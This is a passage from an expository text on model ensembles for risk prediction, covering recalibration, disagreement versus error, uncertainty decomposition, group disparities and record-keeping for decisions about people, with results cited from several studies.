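The members in the two-feature example are already calibrated, so calibrating them before averaging changes nothing and the average stays wrong. Calibrating the average with a temperature of 0.39 turns 0.3 into 0.1 and 0.7 into 0.9, which are the correct values. Applying the same temperature to the members before averaging also gives the right averages, but only by making the members overconfident, since each now gives 0.1 to a group in which 30% have the outcome.

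Rahaman and Thiery found this pattern in image networks too. The joint temperature left the single networks slightly overconfident, and the second and third methods performed about equally well. Wu and Gales compared scaling the members with scaling the average, using four network designs on CIFAR-100. For LeNet, a small, old design, scaling the members cut the ensemble's calibration error from 11.6 points to 3.2, and scaling the average cut it to 2.2. For DenseNet-121, the uncorrected error was only 1.6 points, and neither method changed it noticeably, presumably because averaging happened to cancel out the members' overconfidence. Whether scaling comes before or after averaging makes much less difference here than in Rahaman and Thiery's table. That would make sense if Wu and Gales tuned the members' temperatures to the ensemble's calibration error instead of to each member's own.

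Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared separate and joint scaling on a wider range of tasks, with ensembles of four or eight networks. These are their results when they held out 5% of the training data to choose the temperatures:

| Task | Accuracy gained by averaging | Calibration error, no scaling | Members scaled separately | Joint scaling |
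|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| AG News (news topics) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| NCI1 (chemical compounds) | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

On CIFAR-10 and AG News, scaling the members separately worsened the ensemble's calibration, and the resulting calibration error was a little under twice the gain in accuracy. The ratio was similar in Rahaman and Thiery's experiment, where the error was 13.2 percentage points and the gain was 7.6. On Covertype, averaging barely raised accuracy, and the choice of method made little difference. Joint scaling was never worse than separate scaling, but it was clearly better than no scaling only on CIFAR-10.

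Both kinds of scaling made calibration worse on NCI1. Only about 160 compounds make up 5% of its training records, which may be too few to choose a temperature reliably. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt held out 1%, separate scaling raised the calibration error to 11.3 points. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because with 20% held out, joint scaling still raised the calibration error from 3.9 points to 4.8, even though it improved the log loss as intended. Holding out more records also leaves fewer for training.

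Developers can also take the ensemble into account during training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tried stopping all the networks when the ensemble's held-out log loss stopped improving, instead of stopping each network based on its own log loss. The networks trained for longer and generally became less well calibrated individually. But the ensembles were more accurate, and their calibration improved on three of the tasks and held steady on NCI1. Temperature scaling afterwards gave no significant further benefit.

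Without recalibration, an ensemble can be more accurate than its best members yet fail to beat them on Brier score and log loss. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulated climate data to predict which of four phases the El Niño cycle would be in, from 1 to 24 months ahead. Across all lead times, each ensemble beat all its members on accuracy, Brier score and log loss. At lead times of up to about three months, the ensembles still beat their best members on accuracy, but not on Brier score or log loss. The members were well calibrated, so their average was underconfident, which temperature scaling corrected.

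Some of the problem came from training each network on all 24 lead times at once. McAfee and Barnes also trained four ensembles of ten networks, each on a single lead time. These ensembles beat their best members on every measure but were still miscalibrated.

For decisions about people, calibrating the average afterwards has an advantage over joint scaling, because it can't change which of two people has the higher estimate. Sharpening the members' estimates before averaging can reverse that order, because it moves the average towards a majority vote. For example, estimates of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90 average 0.60. A temperature of 0.1, which would be extreme in practice, turns them into 0.12, 0.12 and nearly 1, which average 0.41.

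A single temperature works poorly for rare outcomes, whichever order the developer chooses. Temperature scaling moves estimates away from 0.5, whereas averaging pulls them towards the overall frequency. Suppose the true risks in the two-feature example were 0.01, 0.09 and 0.17. Calibrated models that each used one feature would give 0.05 or 0.13, and their averages would be 0.05, 0.09 and 0.13. Correcting these averages means lowering the 0.05 and raising the 0.13, but any one temperature moves all three in the same direction. A curve with a second parameter, such as the beta transformation, can lower one and raise the other.

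Recalibration also relies on the held-out people being like those the ensemble will assess. It still worked well when Rahaman and Thiery added noise to the test images. The calibration error was 15.1 points for a plain average and 1.7 for one recalibrated on images without the noise. Recalibration could work less well when the outcome becomes more or less common. In the Catalan prison data, reoffenders were far more common in the training set than in the test set, so an ensemble recalibrated on the training set would overestimate the risk in the test set.

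### Recalibration can raise disagreement

Recalibrating each model separately also changes how much the models disagree. When Cavus tested this on nine credit data sets, recalibration reduced disagreement in the larger ones and increased it in two small ones.

Each result has a plausible explanation. If one model's estimates are generally too high and another's are too low, correcting both brings them closer together. But the corrections are estimated from a limited number of records, so they contain sampling error. Among 50 held-out people with a true risk of 0.3, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.065. Models that group people differently will have different sampling errors, and in a small data set these may be larger than the errors that recalibration removes.

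No amount of data would let recalibration remove disagreement that comes from different information, such as that between Models 1 and 2.

Recalibrating an average also removes some of the stability that averaging gained. In the two-feature example, the correction doubles each estimate's distance from 0.5, so if two ensembles' estimates for someone differed by 0.02, they would differ by about 0.04 after both were corrected. This loss is reasonable in exchange for estimates that match the observed frequencies, but developers who report an ensemble's repeatability should measure it after recalibration.

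### When disagreement equals error

For some ensembles, calibration makes it possible to estimate an error rate without knowing any outcomes. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds, and found that the share of test cases on which two networks disagreed was close to their error rate. A developer could in principle use this disagreement to estimate a model's accuracy on new people before their outcomes are known.

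The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no labels. Let v be the share of all the models a procedure could produce that label a person positive. Two models drawn at random disagree about this person with probability 2v(1 − v). Now take everyone with the same v, and let f be the frequency of the outcome among them. A randomly drawn model is wrong about them with probability v(1 − f) + (1 − v)f. The difference between the two is

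error − disagreement = (1 − 2v)(f − v)

If the vote shares are calibrated, f equals v in every group, so the difference is zero. The average error rate of single models then equals the average rate at which two of them disagree.

This doesn't contradict Ranjan and Gneiting's result, because the members here are not calibrated. Each label is a risk estimate of 0 or 1, which is as overconfident as an estimate can be. Its implied Brier score is zero, and its actual score is the error rate. Twice the spread of the labels is 2v(1 − v), the disagreement rate. By Rahaman and Thiery's formula, the vote share has no overconfidence left when the error rate equals the disagreement rate.

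The equality holds for averages over all the models a procedure could produce, so it may not hold for a particular pair. It also requires the vote shares to be calibrated, which the training procedure does not ensure. For example, a logistic regression fitted by a deterministic method gives the same labels whatever the seed, so its disagreement rate is zero even though it makes errors. The averaged risk estimates can be calibrated even when the vote shares are not.

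In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that a developer needs labeled cases to check whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data, and could use those cases to measure the error rate directly. They also found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful.

The Catalan scoring systems and the chest X-ray networks are far from satisfying the equality between disagreement and error rate. Disagreement was about a quarter of the error rate for the scoring systems and about a fifth for the ResNet50 networks. The models in each set mostly made the same mistakes, so near-unanimous votes were wrong far more often than the vote shares implied.

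### Calibrated estimates for one person

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate can be far from a person's true risk. In the two-feature example, a model that gave everyone the overall frequency would give 0.5 to someone with a = 0 and b = 0. Models 1 and 2 give her 0.3, and the recalibrated average gives her 0.1. All of these estimates are calibrated, but only the recalibrated average puts her below a decision threshold of 0.2.

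The recalibrated average has the best Brier score (0.17, compared with 0.21 for either model and 0.25 for the overall frequency) because it divides people into finer groups. But a third feature might split this woman's group into two halves with true risks of 0.02 and 0.18. The estimate of 0.1 would then be wrong for everyone in the group but still calibrated, because the errors in the two halves cancel out.

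## Whether an average hides the disagreement behind it

An average of 0.5 can come from models that agree or from models that disagree. Suppose every model in an ensemble estimates Ana's risk at 0.5, while half estimate Ben's at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8. Both averages are 0.5, so someone who sees only the averages cannot tell the two cases apart.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so an average of 0.5 implies a variance of 0.25 for both people. The mean of the members' squared estimates equals p̄² plus the spread, which lets us divide this variance into two parts:

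p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The middle term is the outcome variance that a typical member's estimate implies, and the last term is the spread. Entropy, another measure of uncertainty, divides in the same way. The entropy of a risk estimate, in bits, is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the average estimate equals the mean entropy of the members' estimates plus the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence of those estimates from the average. Hsu and Calmon's Rashomon capacity is based on this mean divergence, which here gives every member equal weight.

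| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Members' estimates | all 0.5 | half 0.2, half 0.8 |
| Outcome variance implied by the average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Members' mean outcome variance | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Spread | 0 | 0.09 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Members' mean entropy | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Mean divergence from the average | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |

Researchers often call the members' mean uncertainty aleatoric (due to chance) and the disagreement between members epistemic (due to a lack of knowledge). The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) splits the uncertainty of numerical forecasts in the same way. It describes ensembles of neural networks as the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty in deep learning, although their advantage shrinks once the individual members are well calibrated.

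The two-feature example contradicts the usual reading, on which more knowledge would remove the epistemic part of the variance and leave the aleatoric part. For someone with a = 1 and b = 0, Models 1 and 2 give 0.7 and 0.3, so the split is 0.21 aleatoric plus 0.04 epistemic. A model with both features would give her 0.5, with a variance of 0.25, so the extra knowledge removes none of the total. For someone with a = 0 and b = 0, both models give 0.3, so the split is 0.21 plus 0. A model with both features would give 0.1, with a variance of 0.09, so the extra knowledge removes more than half of the aleatoric part, which is supposed to be irreducible.

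Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the general version of this criticism. How much uncertainty new data would remove depends on how the predictions would change as the data grew. The entropy split only estimates this from the current ensemble members, and the estimate can be far off. They think the disagreement term is often better understood as roughly how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. That makes it useful for choosing which cases to label next, but it is narrower than "what we don't know about Ben".

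### How the split gets lost

A system that stores only p̄ cannot recover either part later. For yes-or-no outcomes, also storing the variance of the members' estimates for each person would be enough to recover both.

Distillation can lose the members' disagreement even earlier. A developer trains one "student" model to reproduce the ensemble's average, to avoid running every member for each new person. A perfect student outputs 0.5 for both Ana and Ben. If the developer then deletes the members, nobody can find out which of the two they disagreed about.

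Some methods train the student to reproduce the distribution of the members' estimates as well as their mean. McAfee and Barnes report that these students perform better than those trained by ordinary distillation, but have difficulty showing more disagreement on inputs unlike the training data. A warning would often be most useful for those inputs.

### When a decision depends only on the average

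Losing the split can be harmless, depending on what someone would have done with it. In the ovarian cancer example, the doctor needed only the average, because the expected harm of each option was linear in the risk. The same holds whenever someone must choose one action now and the loss depends only on that action and the outcome. Ana and Ben should therefore get the same decision, with the same expected loss. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if it is log loss. For a yes-or-no decision where both mistakes are equally bad, it is the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄, which is 0.5 for both Ana and Ben.

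The argument is sound, but each of its assumptions can fail.

One assumption is that the decision-maker accepts the weights. Someone who doesn't may prefer to guard against the worst case. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed case a loss of 2, and nine models estimate a risk of 0.1 while one estimates 0.9. The average risk is 0.18, which gives an expected loss of 0.82 from acting and 0.36 from not acting, so averaging favors not acting. The highest expected loss under any single model is 0.9 from acting and 1.8 from not acting, so a worst-case rule favors acting. The spread changes the decision here only because one model outweighs the other nine, which is hard to defend if all ten are equally good.

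The loss may also depend on more than the action and the outcome. Ben might reasonably object more to a refusal that half the models contradict than Ana would to a refusal based on a 50% risk that all the models agree on. If an organisation counts refusing someone despite such disagreement as an added harm, its loss function also depends on the spread of the models' estimates.

The argument also depends on treating each decision separately. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans to people like Ana and 1,000 to people like Ben, and the same half of the models is right about everyone in Ben's position. In Ana's group, about 500 people will default, give or take 16 or so. In Ben's group, either about 200 or about 800 will default, with equal probability. The expected number of defaults is the same, but a lender that could survive 500 defaults might not survive 800. A hospital planning how many beds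 it needs has the same problem.

The least realistic assumption is probably that nobody can learn more before deciding. Suppose both mistakes have a loss of 1, so that deciding now has an expected loss of 0.5 for either person. If a review could establish which half of the models was right about Ben, his risk would turn out to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the expected loss would fall to 0.2. The review is therefore worth doing if it adds a loss of less than 0.3. The same kind of review would not help with Ana's case, because her models all give the same estimate. If a review adds a loss of 0.1, the organisation should review Ben's case and decide Ana's immediately.

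However, spread measures the value of only this kind of inquiry. An interview might reveal facts missing from every model's inputs, and divide people like Ana into some with a risk of 0.1 and others with a risk of 0.9. The interview would then be worth 0.4 for her, more than the review is worth for Ben, but the ensemble's output would not show this. A rule that refers cases to a person only when the members disagree would not refer hers.

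Appeals work similarly. Ben can point out that half the models estimate his risk at 0.2 and ask which facts about him separate the two halves, whereas Ana can only argue that all the models are wrong. An auditor can look for kinds of people on whom the models disagree and ask the developer for more data on them. All of these uses require the individual models' estimates, so the argument that the average is enough applies to little beyond the decision itself.

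### Does spread predict error?

These uses also assume that spread is informative. If it is only noise, throwing it away does no harm.

For Ana and Ben, spread can't predict the squared error of the average at all. An estimate of 0.5 is wrong by exactly 0.5 whether or not the outcome occurs, so the squared error is always 0.25. More generally, take everyone with the same average p̄ and the same spread, and let f be the frequency of the outcome among them. The expected squared error is

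f · (1 − p̄)² + (1 − f) · p̄²

For a given average estimate p̄, spread can affect the expected squared error only through f, the frequency of the outcome. If the average is calibrated at every level of spread, f equals p̄ and the spread adds no information about the error. Otherwise it may add a lot. Suppose that among people with an average of 0.3, 10% of those with low spread have the outcome and 35% of those with high spread do. The expected squared errors are then 0.13 and 0.23. A developer can compare observed frequencies at different levels of spread for people with the same average and, if the frequencies differ, recalibrate using both the average and the spread.

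The average's distance from the true risk is a separate error. If half of the people in Ben's position have a true risk of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, an average of 0.5 is 0.3 too high for the first half and 0.3 too low for the second. It is still calibrated, because half of the whole group have the outcome. Splitting the group by which ensemble members gave 0.8 would expose the error, as long as those members had correctly identified the higher-risk people.

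Economists have studied the same question for numerical forecasts. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, give a simple case in which disagreement between forecasters does not help predict the error of their average. The outcome is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and each of two forecasters sees only one of the X's. If X₁ and X₂ are independent with mean zero, each forecaster's best forecast is the X they see. The average forecast is half of the sum X₁ + X₂, so its error is the other half plus the noise. The disagreement depends only on the difference X₁ − X₂. If X₁ and X₂ are also normally distributed with equal variance, their sum and difference are independent, so a large disagreement makes a large error no more or less likely.

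They also prove, more generally, that disagreement and squared error are uncorrelated if the forecasts and the outcome are jointly normal, the forecasts are unbiased, and the weights minimise the squared error. With worse weights, the two can be correlated. For example, if one forecaster is much better than the other but both get equal weight, a large disagreement means that the average is far from the good forecast. Disagreement may therefore be most informative in a badly weighted ensemble.

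The result applies to continuous outcomes under strict conditions, so it shows only that disagreement can be uninformative. Knüppel and Krüger's own data gave mixed results when they combined two forecasts of American inflation from 1976 to 2018. One quarter ahead, disagreement seemed to help predict the squared error, especially when the weights were far from the best ones. Five quarters ahead, it made little difference, and with equal weights, leaving it out of the combined forecast's stated variance significantly improved its scores.

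### Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that disagreement between neural networks added almost nothing to what the networks' own uncertainty already showed about whether inputs had changed. Many researchers had expected disagreement to reveal such changes, because networks should agree on images like their training data and diverge on others. The study used ensembles of five networks, ten for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but when the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members had the same mean uncertainty, the amount of disagreement was nearly identical.

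They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network that had the same overall Brier score. The spread for an image equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging, so they could check whether the larger network improved on the same images. It largely did, with a correlation between the two sets of improvements of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set.

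Abe and colleagues conclude that an ensemble's diversity offers no significant benefit over a suitably chosen single model. That is a reasonable answer to whether to build an ensemble or a bigger network, which was their question, but it doesn't settle whether to keep the spread of the members' estimates once an ensemble exists. If the spread shows where a better model would change the estimate, it can help anyone deciding whose case to examine again.

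*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested whether the entropy split separates two kinds of uncertainty in practice. They applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet, including ensembles. For every method, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also measured how well each method's best uncertainty score ranked wrong predictions above correct ones. Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary single network's.

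An organisation would therefore probably review much the same cases whether it ranked all its cases by spread or by the members' own uncertainty. The correlation is less informative about pairs like Ana and Ben. Spread and the members' own uncertainty are both close to zero whenever the members are all confident and agree, which raises the correlation across a whole data set. But among people with the same averaged risk of a yes-or-no outcome, the two add up to a constant, so one must fall by exactly as much as the other rises.

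McAfee and Barnes found a case in which spread showed a problem that the members' own uncertainty did not. They trained their El Niño ensembles on simulated data up to 1949, 2024 or 2098, then tested all three on simulations running to 2098. By about 2040 the forecasts were getting worse and the spread was growing, more so in the two ensembles not trained on the later decades. But for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the members' mean uncertainty fell slightly, so someone monitoring only that figure might have thought the forecasts were improving.

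The difference from the image results may come from the kind of outcome. Most everyday photographs have one clear label, so uncertainty about one usually reflects the network's limitations. The state of the Pacific a year ahead is hard for even a good model to predict. In the climate data, spread and member uncertainty were moderately correlated for short-range forecasts, but the correlation reversed at longer range. Predicting rearrest or loan default seems closer to the climate problem than to labelling photographs. This is a reason to expect spread to be useful there, but it is only an analogy.

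Even in this study, spread was a poor guide to the size of the errors. The forecasts worsened most when they started from La Niña conditions, the cool phase of the El Niño cycle, but spread grew by similar amounts in every phase. McAfee and Barnes therefore treat rising spread as a warning that the inputs have changed, and don't use it to predict how large the model's errors will be.

### Whether the members cover the truth

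A spread of zero is reassuring only if the ensemble's members would have disagreed if the data had supported more than one estimate. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) points out that epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data, so there is no correct value to compare the spread with. The spread depends on which models the developer trained and on what varied between them.

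*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) proposes a partial check. If the ensemble's members represent the uncertainty properly, the true risks should be among their weighted averages, so at least one weighted average should be calibrated. The test searches for the weights that give the lowest calibration error on held-out data. It then compares that error with the errors that arise by chance in simulated data where some weighted average is exactly right. Ensembles of neural networks often failed this test.

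Passing the test would not have proved much either. In the two-feature example, the pair passes because putting all the weight on Model 1 gives a calibrated predictor. Yet both models assign a risk of 0.3 to people whose true risk is 0.1, so any weighted average of the two also assigns them 0.3.

### Whose disagreement disappears

A single level of disagreement reported for a whole population can hide a much higher level in one group. In the rearrest data used in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, conflicting estimates were twice as common among Hispanic people as among white people.

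Experiments on artificial data suggest one reason. The researchers created a majority and a minority whose features followed different patterns, so a model had to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on the other. When the groups were the same size, 53% of people had conflicting estimates. With ten majority members for each minority member, only 7% did, but the share was much higher in the minority than in the majority. The minority was then about 9% of the population, so the overall 7% could include up to three-quarters of its members. Errors in a small group add little to the average loss, so near-best models can differ widely in their estimates for that group.

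In two of the real data sets where positive outcomes were uncommon, the conflicting estimates were often for people who had the outcome. Unusual people were also more likely to get conflicting estimates, while fewer than 10% of records with more than 20 duplicates had them. These measurements come from the most extreme near-best models. An ensemble of ordinarily trained models would disagree less, and the disagreement might not be split among these groups in the same proportions.

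### Unequal gains from averaging

Spread also determines which groups benefit from averaging. The ambiguity decomposition holds within any group, so averaging improves a group's Brier score, compared with the classifiers' average score, by the group's mean spread. Groups on which the classifiers disagree more therefore gain more, and a group gains nothing if the classifiers all make the same mistakes on it.

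Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, tested whether ensembles help some groups more than others, using two collections of face photographs and one of chest X-rays. They trained 1,000 networks and combined them in ensembles of ten. Averaging improved performance on every task, but it often changed the gaps between groups. The largest changes widened the gaps, though the gaps narrowed in some tasks. In one of the clearest cases, the task was to predict whether the person in a photograph was at least 40. The table shows the gaps between men and women for this task, in percentage points. The true-positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model labels positive.

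| Predictor | Accuracy | Gap in share labelled positive | Gap in true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 79.4% | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 81.6% | 19.4 | 17.1 |
| Ensemble with separate thresholds | 81.8% | 17.6 | 15.7 |

The gap in true-positive rates widened because the rate rose for men and stayed the same for women. Women still benefited, because their false-positive rate fell more than men's. Neither group was worse off on either measure, so whether the ensemble is less fair depends on whether equal gains matter more than fewer errors for both groups. The effect was smaller on the chest X-rays, where the gap in true-positive rates between age groups grew by 0.8 points.

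To test the cause, Schweighofer and colleagues built a task in which they controlled how much the networks disagreed. The networks had to tell T-shirts from shirts, and each input was a pair of pictures. In one group of inputs the two pictures were identical, and in the other they showed different garments of the same kind. The networks disagreed more on the second group because some could rely on one picture and some on the other. Averaging raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%. Almost all the benefit went to the second group, and the gap in true-positive rates between the groups grew from 8.0 to 13.3 points.

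If an ensemble's members disagree most about a minority group, averaging should improve that group's Brier score the most, but it also hides the most disagreement. Accuracy is a greater concern for a group whose errors the members share, and estimates for that group can look reliable because the members' predictions differ little.

Schweighofer and colleagues recommend setting a separate decision threshold for each group. They chose the thresholds on validation data to bring each gap back to the level of the single networks, and the ensemble lost no accuracy. On a different task, predicting gender, a stricter version cut the gap between age groups in the share labelled positive from 14.2 points to 5.5, while accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 91.1%. When they chose thresholds on one collection of faces and applied them to the other, the method still reduced the gaps but missed the strict target.

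Separate thresholds have drawbacks that these figures don't measure. The organisation has to know each person's group, and two people with the same risk estimate can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. The thresholds also don't show disagreement about an individual. Ben's estimate is still 0.5, with no indication that half the members' estimates for him are 0.2.

### What an organisation has to keep

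A defender of averaging can reply that using a single model hides more. A single network might give Ben 0.2 or 0.8 depending on its seed, and the user wouldn't see that a different seed would have given the other estimate. Either estimate implies an outcome variance of 0.16. Their average, 0.5, implies a variance of 0.25, which includes the disagreement but doesn't show how much of the total came from it. An ensemble's developer can also look up the members' estimates, whereas a developer with one model would have to train more.

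That advantage lasts only while the records are kept. The average and the variance are enough to calculate the split, but the vote, the conflict ratio and the range of estimates require each member's estimate at the time of the decision. If the developer recalibrates the average, the final risk is no longer the members' mean, so the record should include both values. The organisation also needs to keep the members, with a note of what varied between them, because a small spread across seeds, for instance, does not measure how much the estimate depends on the training sample.

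How to report the models' disagreement depends on who needs the information. A reviewer or an applicant will get more from "half the models estimate this risk at 0.2 and half at 0.8" than from a variance of 0.09. An auditor needs the spread of estimates for each group, along with error rates, because a low spread may only mean that the models make the same mistakes.

Ten estimates take about 40 bytes, so the records for a million applicants would fit in 40 megabytes. Running ten models for every applicant is more demanding, which is why developers distil them into a single student model. A compromise would be to use the student for routine decisions and keep the members for appeals and audits. Running the members only for people close to the threshold would miss some disputed cases. Ben's average of 0.5, for example, is well above a threshold of 0.3, although half the members would label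 him negative. Running the full ensemble on a random sample of applicants would show how often that happens.
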